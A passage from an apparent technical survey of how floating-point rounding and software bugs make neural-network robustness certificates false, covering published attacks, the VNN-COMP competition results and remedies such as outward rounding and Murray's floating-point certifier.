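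They trained one small network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The certifier proved robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST test images at L-infinity radius 0.1, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. From each test set they drew 32 certified images at random and attacked each one in three steps:

1. Dim the image by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, until the certifier only just certifies it. Lowering the factor by another ten-millionth loses the certificate.
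2. Use the certifier to find the point in the ball around the dimmed image where the margin is smallest. At this point the margin is very close to zero.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the values at that point without leaving the ball, and keep those that lower the margin computed by the deployed network, until the class changes.

The third step works because rounding makes the scores erratic at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel value by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated by up to about two millionths in most of the software they tested, and by more than a hundred times as much in one version. No ReLU switched on or off, so without rounding the scores would have changed linearly.

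They repeated the attack on five implementations of convolution that come with PyTorch, a widely used software library. Convolution applies the same weighted sum to every small patch of an image. The table gives the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a point in the certified ball that the deployed network classified differently.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
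| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, second method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 involved the Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. Many of the attack's failures occurred because the certifier ran out of time in the second step, so the attack might have found more false certificates with a faster certifier.

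Jia and Rinard found false certificates at the usual radii, but only for images they had adjusted until the verifier could barely certify them. They didn't refute the certificate of any unmodified test image, so their attack gives no reason to doubt the 94.63% and 44.73% figures. The attack matters more for a system that certifies each input as it arrives, because an attacker can dim an image before submitting it.

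Incomplete certifiers resisted this attack. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are loose, so it certifies an image only when there is some margin to spare.

To make CROWN issue a false certificate, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. Their network has two classes. The first class's score is the output of a ReLU unit, and the second's is fixed at 10⁻⁷. The unit's bias is set so that, in exact arithmetic, the unit stays off everywhere in the ball and the second class always wins. CROWN merges the earlier layers into a single table of weights to save time, then uses it to prove that the unit stays off. The deployed network runs those layers one after another and rounds differently. At some points in the ball, rounding switches the unit on and lifts its output above 10⁻⁷, which changes the class.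 Jia and Rinard found such points for all five implementations. They add that a designer could multiply both scores by 10⁷ to make them look ordinary.

### Certified radii that come out too large

Rounding in the certifier's own calculation can make a certificate false by overstating the radius. Suppose a linear classifier answers A when x₁ + x₂ is positive and B otherwise. The distance from the input (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A certifier that keeps three significant digits rounds √2 to 1.41 and gets a radius of 1/1.41, or 0.709. If an attacker moves the input 0.708 straight towards the boundary, the answer changes, although the move is shorter than the computed radius.

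Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched systematically for certificates that rounding error makes false. For linear classifiers, they moved the input towards the boundary by the computed radius. They then tried thousands of small variations on that move, replacing values with neighbouring floating-point numbers, until one changed the predicted class.

The length of the attacker's move is also a computed number, and rounding can make it look shorter than it is. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes under two threat models. Under the weak one, an attack counts if the length computed by ordinary software is within the certified radius. The strong one requires an upper bound on the true length to be within that radius.

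| Classifier | Certificate | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Very small network for two digits | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small network for ten digits | Mixed-integer programming | 15.83% | not tested |
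| The same design with positive hidden weights | Mixed-integer programming | 60.76% | not tested |
| Smoothed MNIST classifier | Randomized smoothing | up to 21.11% | not tested |

For the networks with deterministic certificates, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example by moving the image in steps of 0.00001 until the class changed. They then tested whether the certifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. A sound certifier would never do so, but the mixed-integer one did in 1,531 of 9,671 tests on the ordinary ten-digit network.

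The sharp drop from the weak to the strong model suggests that most successes against linear classifiers depended on underestimating the length of the attacker's move. The networks were tested only under the weak model, so some of their certificates may have been true. The 60.76% figure also comes from a network that Jin and colleagues describe as artificially trained, with a validation accuracy of only 84.14%.

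Unlike Jia and Rinard, they attacked unmodified test images, but they attacked each one at its own radius, the largest the certifier would accept. For one MNIST image, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. An error that small affects certified accuracy at a fixed radius such as 0.3 only if an image's true radius is below 0.3 by less than the error, which will almost never happen.

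Jin and colleagues show that no fixed amount subtracted from every radius will always fix the problem. Their counterexample is a linear classifier with inputs and a bias in the billions, whose computed radius is wrong by as much as 1,000. The radius is above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is minute, and pixel values between 0 and 1 could never produce an error that large. Jia and Rinard likewise reject verifying a network at 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because a designer can scale the numbers inside a network to make the errors as large as needed.

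Interval arithmetic did work for the random linear classifiers. It replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value. When Jin and colleagues used the lower end of the range as the radius, the success rate of their attacks fell to zero under both threat models.

### A Lipschitz constant of zero

The Lipschitz check certifies an input at radius r if its margin exceeds L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the program computes too small a value for L, every radius comes out too large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports an extreme case of this in a published certifier by Leino and coworkers.

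They built a toy network with one input x and two scores, c·x and −c·x, where c is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that single precision can store at full accuracy. The true Lipschitz constant of the margin is 2c, but the certifier computed a constant L of 0, probably because it squares the weights along the way and c² is so small that single precision rounds it to zero. L·r is then 0 for any radius r, so the certifier treated every output as robust at every radius, even though the network's answer changes at x = 0.

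Nobody would use such a network, but a designer can hide tiny weights in a useful one. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the function unchanged, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network to exploit a related flaw in the same certifier. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at L2 radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

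This second flaw was a programming mistake, not a rounding error. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a billionth to the length of a vector, which noticeably lowered its estimate of L when the weights were small. Brau and colleagues point out another risk in power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing the spectral norm. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant even with perfect arithmetic.

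Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions and approaches the norm from above, and they used a program verifier to prove the code correct. On normally trained networks, the two certifiers gave almost the same results. The old one certified 95.76% of MNIST images at radius 0.3 and the new one 95.74%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, the figures were 46.42% and 46.12%. The flaws in the old program therefore made little difference unless someone set out to exploit them.

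### Noise that reveals the original input

Randomized smoothing avoids one of the two problems because its theorem holds for any base classifier. A network that rounds is just a different base classifier, as long as its answer to one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. The certificate is still vulnerable to rounding error in the step that adds the noise.

Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, demonstrate this with a few lines of code. Their base classifier takes a single number x and returns class 1 if

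(x − a) + a = x,

where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. Otherwise it returns class 0. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so the answer is always class 1. In floating point, subtracting a can cut off the last digits of x, and adding a back doesn't restore them. If x is itself the sum of a and some noise, the earlier addition has already removed those digits, and the equation almost always holds. The base classifier can therefore detect whether a noisy number started out as a.

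With σ at 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, nearly all the votes at the input a go to class 1. The smoothing procedure then certifies a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the usual formula for the vote bound. But the input 0 is 0.82 away from a, and class 1 loses there with 46% of the votes. This error is much larger than the others in this section, which mostly affect distant decimal places.

The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping. Voráček and Hein found that in floating point they barely overlap when the input has many values. If at least half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are above 4/255, there is another image, differing by at most 2/255 in each value, whose noisy copies almost never match those the first image can produce. The probability that a noisy copy of one could also have come from the other is at most about 2 in 10 million, so the chance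 that even one of 100,000 copies could have come from both is at most about 2%. Without further assumptions, the votes at one image therefore provide almost no information about the votes at the other.

Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two broad classes. Its certified accuracy is 100% at L2 radius 3, yet each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. Such a classifier needs only ordinary linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest company could combine it with a normal network and use it only near the images of a known test set. Voráček and Hein compare such a company to the carmakers whose vehicles detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

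Their repair removes the telltale digits by rounding every noisy value to a whole pixel step before the network receives it. Ordinary random number generators also make rounding errors, so the program draws the rounded values directly instead of generating noise and then rounding it. To do this, it uses random integers and a table of probabilities computed to high precision. For the input a in the example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which is correctly below 0.82.

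On real networks the repair changes very little. Voráček and Hein compared the two procedures on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using networks that others had trained.

| Noise level σ | L2 radius | Standard procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

We would expect random sampling to produce small differences in either direction. The repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per image when it reused the same noise for all images, compared with 9.82 seconds for the standard procedure. It took 31.7 seconds when it used fresh noise for each image.

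This suggests that published smoothing results are about right for honestly trained networks, though Voráček and Hein warn that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Some researchers still use the standard software and state the limitation. For example, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) states its guarantees for real arithmetic and does not claim that they hold against an attacker who exploits rounding.

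### How much rounding matters for honestly trained networks

Murray tested the certifier that he and his co-authors had verified. It calculates exactly, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The Lipschitz check usually certifies a radius smaller than the true one, and this margin might have been large enough to keep rounding from making any certificate false.

Murray started from a test image, used a standard attack to cross into another class, and then narrowed the search to the boundary between the two classes. Near the boundary, he looked for a certified point whose ball contained a point that the deployed network classified differently. He collected 30 such pairs for each of three networks and each of three number formats, and checked every pair in exact arithmetic.

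| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The check overestimates how far the margin can fall by some fraction of L·r, so this excess is close to zero when r is. Rounding can still move the scores by a fixed amount, however close together the two inputs are, which is why the check fails at these radii.

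The single-precision radii are all far too small to matter in practice. The standard L2 radii for these networks are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and each is at least 70,000 times as large as any radius in that row.

Murray therefore ran a second search under the conditions a user would care about. It started from unmodified test images, used the standard radii, and considered only 8-bit images, in which every pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. For each certified image, Murray used a PGD-based attack, with five attempts of 200 steps each, to look for another 8-bit image within the radius that the deployed network classified differently. The search found no counterexample for any of the roughly 22,500 certified images across the three test sets.

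The search could have missed some, but the result makes sense. Most certified images pass the check by a wide margin, and these networks' rounding errors are tiny in single precision. Voráček and Hein had predicted this, estimating the error at about 10⁻⁸ per layer and arguing that a network with a small Lipschitz constant would not magnify it much.

The margin is much smaller in half precision. The largest radius in that row, 0.009, is only about 16 times smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 radius. The search over ordinary test images covered only single precision, so it doesn't show whether such images keep valid certificates in half precision. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, the network with the best deterministic results on ImageNet. Its designers used reduced precision to save computation while aiming to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. Whether the constant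 is 1 depends on the arithmetic used throughout, not only in the final check.

### Networks designed to produce false certificates

The usual threat model allows an attacker to change only the input. Someone who downloads or buys a network also has to consider whether its designer was honest. Murray tested this case by altering the same three networks.

The alteration adds a large constant to every unit in the last hidden layer, a million in the MNIST network, and then subtracts its effect from the scores. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active, but in single precision they don't. Near a million, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 1/16, so a unit with the value 0.20 becomes 1,000,000.1875 and a unit with the value 0.02 becomes exactly 1,000,000. The output layer then adds up many such large numbers, which introduces further errors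 in proportion to their size. Subtracting the constant's effect returns the scores to their normal size but leaves errors about a million times as large as in the original network.

The altered MNIST network still classifies 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray repeated the search over 8-bit test images at the standard radii.

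| Network | Constant added | False certificates found, original network | False certificates found, altered network | Share of the altered network's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The other two networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss counterexamples, so there may be more false certificates than it found. Restricting the certifier to ordinary 8-bit images wouldn't help, because both images in every pair were already 8-bit.

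### Why a real-arithmetic certifier treats both networks alike

Suppose rounding can move the margin by at most e anywhere in the ball, and let m be the margin that the deployed network computes for the original input. The exact margin there is at least m − e. Elsewhere in the ball the exact margin is at least m − e − L·r, and the margin that the deployed network computes is at least m − 2e − L·r. To guarantee that the deployed network's answer stays the same, a certifier therefore needs

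m > L·r + 2e.

The ordinary check leaves out 2e. If an input passes that check by 0.1, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ won't make the certificate false, but an error of 0.1 could.

The original and altered networks differ almost only in e. Adding a constant doesn't change how fast the scores respond to the input, so L is exactly the same, and the margins are nearly identical. The certifier therefore issues practically the same certificates for both. This also explains why Voráček and Hein's prediction holds for the original networks but not for the altered ones. The Lipschitz constant limits how much later layers magnify an error, but the size of a new error depends on how large the numbers in the layer are, which the constant doesn't limit.

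Like the Lipschitz check, any certifier that analyses only the exact function, even a complete one, has almost nothing to distinguish the two networks by, because they are almost the same in exact arithmetic. A larger L would not help either, because L·r shrinks to zero with the radius and the rounding error does not. A certifier can rule out these false certificates only by bounding e for the particular network and the arithmetic it runs on, as Murray's newer certifier does.

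## Is the network that was verified the one that runs?

Bounding a deployed network's rounding error requires knowing what arithmetic the network runs on. But a certifier usually receives only a file of layers and weights, which doesn't specify the arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for everything the deployed network can output.

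### How the output depends on the machine

Rounding depends on the number format and on the order of addition, which can vary even on a single machine. A graphics card splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. If the order of combination varies, the same image can get slightly different scores on two runs of the same program. The number of images a program handles at once can also affect the scores, since the software may arrange its sums differently for one image than for ten.

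A deployed network can have several possible outputs for the same input. A certificate holds for that network only if every output it might produce, for every machine-representable input in the ball, gives the same class.

### Why interval arithmetic can miss an output

Carefully designed certifiers account for their own rounding errors with interval arithmetic, rounding the lower end of the range down and the upper end up after every operation. The final range always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the result that another machine computes.

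Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 3, 3, 4 and 1,000.

| Order of addition | Result on the machine | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 + 4 + 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,010 to 1,010 |
| 1,000 + 3 + 3 + 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,030 |

If the machine starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,003 back to 1,000 and loses the other small numbers in the same way. A certifier that adds the small numbers first proves that the sum is exactly 1,010, which is true in real arithmetic. But if the deployed network starts with 1,000, it gets 1,000, which is outside the proved range.

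Szász and colleagues prove a general version of this. The certifier's range contains the exact sum, whatever order the certifier adds in. Its lower bound also holds for the machine if the certifier uses the order that gives the machine's lowest result, and its upper bound holds if the certifier uses the order that gives the highest. But if the machine may add in any order, then for some numbers and some order of addition, the certifier's range excludes a result that the machine can produce.

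Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. The paper conjectures that finding the right order is NP-hard. CROWN and related methods are more elaborate but have the same problem, because they reduce to interval arithmetic when they add known numbers.

The proposition shows that such sums exist, but it does not show that they are common. Murray searched ordinary test images and found no false certificates for honestly trained networks.

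### Networks from a hostile supplier

A dishonest supplier can make the discrepancy large. In 2021, Zombori and coworkers showed that a supplier can exploit rounding errors in the certifier's solver to deliver a network that behaves differently from what was verified. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this is possible even when the certifier's bounds are correct for the network in real arithmetic, because the deployed network can behave differently from the real-arithmetic one.

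The researchers made five altered versions of an MNIST network and tested eight certifiers on the first 100 test images, using four of the versions for each certifier setup. Each version would misclassify the images if run in a certain way, so a practically sound certifier should have reported a certified accuracy of 0%. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN reported 0% for only one version. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono reported it for two, and the paper attributes the extra success to luck. For two of the versions, all eight certifiers reported a certified accuracy above 0%, so none of them is practically sound.

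One of those two versions behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They still count it as a failure, because nobody can list every order a complex system might use. The other version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

A buyer who measures accuracy on the machine that will run the network would notice a drop to 0.11%. But the buyer would have to repeat the test after any change of hardware, software or batch size. On the same graphics card, one of the five versions got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

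### Wrong answers from verification tools

Ordinary programming mistakes also produce false certificates. The Lipschitz certifier by Leino and coworkers had one besides those described earlier. Tobler and colleagues found that it certified, at any radius, every input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input is normally on the boundary between classes, so the correct radius is zero. They found such inputs for all three of their networks.

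In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, as Ladner and colleagues explain. A tool should therefore give an answer only if the probability that it is correct is above 15/16, and otherwise report "unknown".

The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. A false certificate is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, a tool called Marabou certified every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. No competitor could refute any of these answers, which were later found to be unsound.

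Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that changed the network's answer on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring counterexamples to work exactly on their own machines, then allowing an error of a millionth. The table counts the answers judged wrong, including those where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply it.

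| Tool | Exact check | Error of a millionth allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

When the organisers allowed a tolerance in checking counterexamples, they accepted more of them, and these contradicted more certificates. But a network can be robust under the exact conditions and not under the conditions relaxed by the tolerance, so a certificate and a counterexample for the same query can both be right.

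In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly, and computed its output with fixed versions of the software. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample can't prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

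Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one answer judged wrong. Agate had 955 such answers, but a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid, so this is not a count of false certificates. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 queries. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, had none and solved 3,108.

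Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch false certificates that no competitor can refute. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points within the perturbation balls and kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 inputs that are known not to be robust, so any certificate for one of them is false.

Three tools issued false certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all ten non-robust inputs on two networks with average-pooling layers when run in one of their two search modes. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 non-robust inputs on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, though they couldn't process the vision transformers.

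An average-pooling layer slides a small window across the image and outputs the average at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on a library that assumed the window always moves by its own width. On networks where it doesn't, the library silently computed wrong bounds, and comparing the two tools would not have revealed the mistake because both had it.

The library's developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool used an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, also helped create the benchmark that exposed that tool's error.

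The benchmark uses random inputs with at most 75 values and only two classes. A tool that passes may still have errors in parts that these small networks don't use. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 queries from a version of this benchmark.

### Resizing, quantization and updates

A system usually processes an image before the network receives it, and the certificate covers only changes to the processed image. Suppose a program halves the width and height of a photograph by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. A change of L2 length d in the photograph then has length at most d/2 in the smaller image, so a certificate of radius 0.5 at the network's input covers changes of up to 1 in the photograph. If the program instead keeps one pixel from each block, the same certificate covers only changes of up to 0.5.

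Some resizing methods enlarge changes to pixel values. Bicubic interpolation sharpens edges by giving some neighbouring pixels negative weights. In one common version, a point midway between pixels gets weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. An attacker who changes every pixel value by up to two steps of 1/255, with signs matching the weights, can change the resized value by up to 3.125 steps. A certificate of L-infinity radius 2/255 at the network's input then covers only 1.28 steps in the original image.

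Rescaling the inputs changes what a certified radius means. Murray certifies a classifier of particle-physics measurements at L2 radius 0.1 after standardising each measurement. The radius is therefore 0.1 standard deviations, and its size in the original units depends on which measurement the attacker alters.

Quantization changes the network itself. It stores the weights with fewer digits so that the network takes less memory and runs faster. For example, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.40625 if the format allows only multiples of 1/64. A certificate for the original network doesn't automatically hold for the quantized one. If quantization moves the margin by at most q anywhere in the ball, the original margin m has to satisfy

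m > L·r + q,

where L is the original network's Lipschitz constant and r is the radius. Otherwise, someone has to certify the quantized network directly. Tools exist that bound the difference between a network and its quantized version, but Murray notes that they treat both as exact mathematics.

Retraining changes the weights too, even if the new network has the same name and nearly the same accuracy. A Lipschitz certifier must then compute a new constant before it can certify anything, and researchers must measure certified accuracy again. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues took 19 hours to compute the constant for a CIFAR-10 network, which would make frequent updates difficult. Murray's newer certifier takes about 20 seconds for the same network.

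### Outward rounding

The established remedy for false certificates caused by rounding is to round every bound outwards, as interval arithmetic does, and to add an allowance for the network's own rounding. ERAN, a set of certifiers from ETH Zürich that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, does this.

Allowing for rounding barely reduces certified accuracy in double precision, but it can reduce it greatly in single precision, the format most of these networks use. Murray measured the reduction for GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, on five networks with L-infinity radii between 0.003 and 0.011. The table gives certified accuracy with no allowance, a partial allowance and the full allowance for single-precision rounding. The partial allowance is Murray's own modification, which counts too little rounding and so favours ERAN.

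| Network | No allowance | Partial allowance | Full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 classes of handwritten characters) | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 classes) | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The losses are this large because GPUPoly adds an allowance to each product in its calculation, and the allowances grow as they pass through the layers. The comparison comes from the developer of a competing certifier, and the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, so ERAN might do better on other networks.

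Outward rounding also doesn't remove the dependence on the order of addition. DeepPoly and DeepZ each missed two of the four altered networks the researchers tested them on. Murray classes both as sound for floating-point execution, while Szász and colleagues found that they are not sound for every deployment. These descriptions are compatible if Murray's assumes a known number format and order of addition.

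Other tools that account for the network's rounding handle only small networks. FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, has been shown to work on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. General program verifiers can in principle check a network translated into C, but they solved few of the queries in a benchmark with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### Verified code and checkable proofs

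To rule out mistakes in their certifier, Tobler and colleagues wrote it in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. Their specification requires every certified output to satisfy the definition of robustness. This excludes all the mistakes they found in the older certifier, including those caused by rounding in its own calculations.

The new program certifies almost as many inputs as the old one. But because it calculates with exact fractions, computing the Lipschitz constants takes 17 minutes even for the MNIST network. After that, each input takes about 8 milliseconds.

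The method is also limited to fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. At L2 radius 0.141, the CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 35.95%, compared with 81.7% for LipNeXt. The guarantee also assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, the assumption behind Murray's false certificates.

A certifier can supply each certificate with a proof that a much simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a certificate needs an argument that covers every input in the ball. For ReLU networks, the certifier can split the problem into cases and show that the conditions for a counterexample contradict one another in each case.

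The toy network from the introduction shows what such a proof contains. Its two hidden units always have the same value, z, so its margin is z + 0.05. If both units are on, z is at least 0, and a counterexample would also need z + 0.05 to be 0 or less. Adding these two conditions gives 0.05 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The checker only has to do this addition for every case and confirm that no case is missing, regardless of how the certifier found the cases.

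Zhou and colleagues point out that existing work of this kind is tied to particular certifiers, so it cannot test most other tools. The VNN-COMP organisers describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal. The checker must also represent the network correctly. A checker that used the same wrong formula for average pooling as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have accepted their false certificates. A checked proof about the network in real arithmetic also does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

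### Fixing the arithmetic in advance

Another approach is to make the deployed network's arithmetic predictable. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is practically sound if the network always adds in the same known order and the certifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. The operator then can't use software or hardware that changes the order for speed, because the certificates would no longer apply.

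Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 0.001. Adding these multiples is exact, so the order of addition does not affect the total, provided that no intermediate total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The machine rounds only when it reduces a product to a multiple of the unit, and rounding to the nearest multiple causes an error of at most half a unit.

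*No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point networks as a route to practical soundness but doesn't test them. The certifier would have to analyse the fixed-point version of the network and prove that no sum overflows. A coarse fixed-point unit could also lower the network's accuracy.

Certifiable networks can exist even with floating-point rounding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a floating-point network that gives exactly the same answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. The theorem assumes a fixed order of addition and doesn't provide a practical way to train such a network.

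### Murray's floating-point certifier

Murray keeps the Lipschitz check and adds an allowance for rounding in the deployed network. Instead of following each sum one addition at a time, the certifier uses a standard formula for the largest possible error. If rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u of its size, the error in a sum of n terms is at most

n·u / (1 − n·u) × the sum of the terms' sizes.

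In the three-digit example, u is 0.005 and n is 4, so the error is at most about 21. The proved range is then about 989 to 1,031, which contains both 1,010 and 1,000. This textbook formula holds for every order of addition, so Murray's allowance should also cover reordered sums, as long as the machine rounds each operation in the standard way.

The certifier combines these errors layer by layer and bounds their effect on the margin at every point in the ball. It certifies an input only if the margin exceeds L·r plus this bound. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. On the three networks that Murray altered to produce false certificates, it certifies no inputs at the standard radii.

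In standard mode, the allowance for rounding depends only on the weights and the size of the input. For evaluation before deployment, Murray also runs the network in double precision on each test input and measures how large its intermediate values get. The resulting allowance is smaller but still sound. The table compares certified accuracy in both modes with the figure that ignores rounding in the network. HIGGS is the particle-physics task, and its radius is in standard deviations.

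| Network and L2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Standard mode | With measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

On CIFAR-10, standard mode loses more than half of the certified accuracy, and measurement recovers a little over half of the loss. Most of the lost certificates are probably true, since Murray's search found no false ones among the CIFAR-10 test images. The certifier rejects them because it has to cover the worst case.

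Murray traces the loss to the size of the inputs relative to the certified radius. Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, and the inputs in the CIFAR-10 calculation have an L2 length of about 29, which is 207 times the radius. As a result, the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than the average allowance for the attacker, L·r. For EMNIST-ByClass, the inputs are 35 times the radius, and the average allowance for rounding is only 8% as large as the allowance for the attacker. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses less than a percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

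Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card, even with only a partial allowance for rounding. Both tools lose some certified accuracy by accounting for the network's rounding, but Murray's loses much less on four of the five networks in the ERAN comparison, and slightly less on MNIST.

Its guarantee still rests on several assumptions. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, although much of the theory is more general. The machine must round every operation separately to the nearest number it can store. Some software, including the common library TensorFlow in single precision, instead replaces extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with different software. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but its proof has not been checked by computer. The theory also does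 not cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

A proof assistant has checked the main theorems, but not the Python program that applies them. Murray tested the program against the verified Dafny certifier and got the same results for the parts that ignore rounding in the network. The correctness of the remaining parts depends on careful inspection.

The method also fails at low precision. In half precision, u is about 0.0005. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 terms, so n·u is 1.5 and the error formula no longer gives a bound. The certifier rejects that network and certifies no inputs on the others. ERAN also fails in half precision, certifying none of the five image networks even with Murray's partial allowance.

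## How should a certified result be reported and relied on?

Murray lists the assumptions behind the floating-point certifier, including the type of network and the parts of the software that nobody has formally checked. An abstract or policy paper may describe a certified result in only one sentence, which can leave out even the norm and the radius.

### How claims lose their limits

In the best-known result on randomized smoothing, for example, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5.

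The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), cites this work in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes smoothing as a way to make any classifier certifiably robust, and credits it with "provable robustness" against L2 attacks, even on ImageNet. NIST also says that only some test samples get a certificate and that smoothing lowers accuracy. But it gives neither the radius nor the percentage of samples certified, so readers can't tell how small the radius is or that the classifier had no certified correct answer on half of the photographs.

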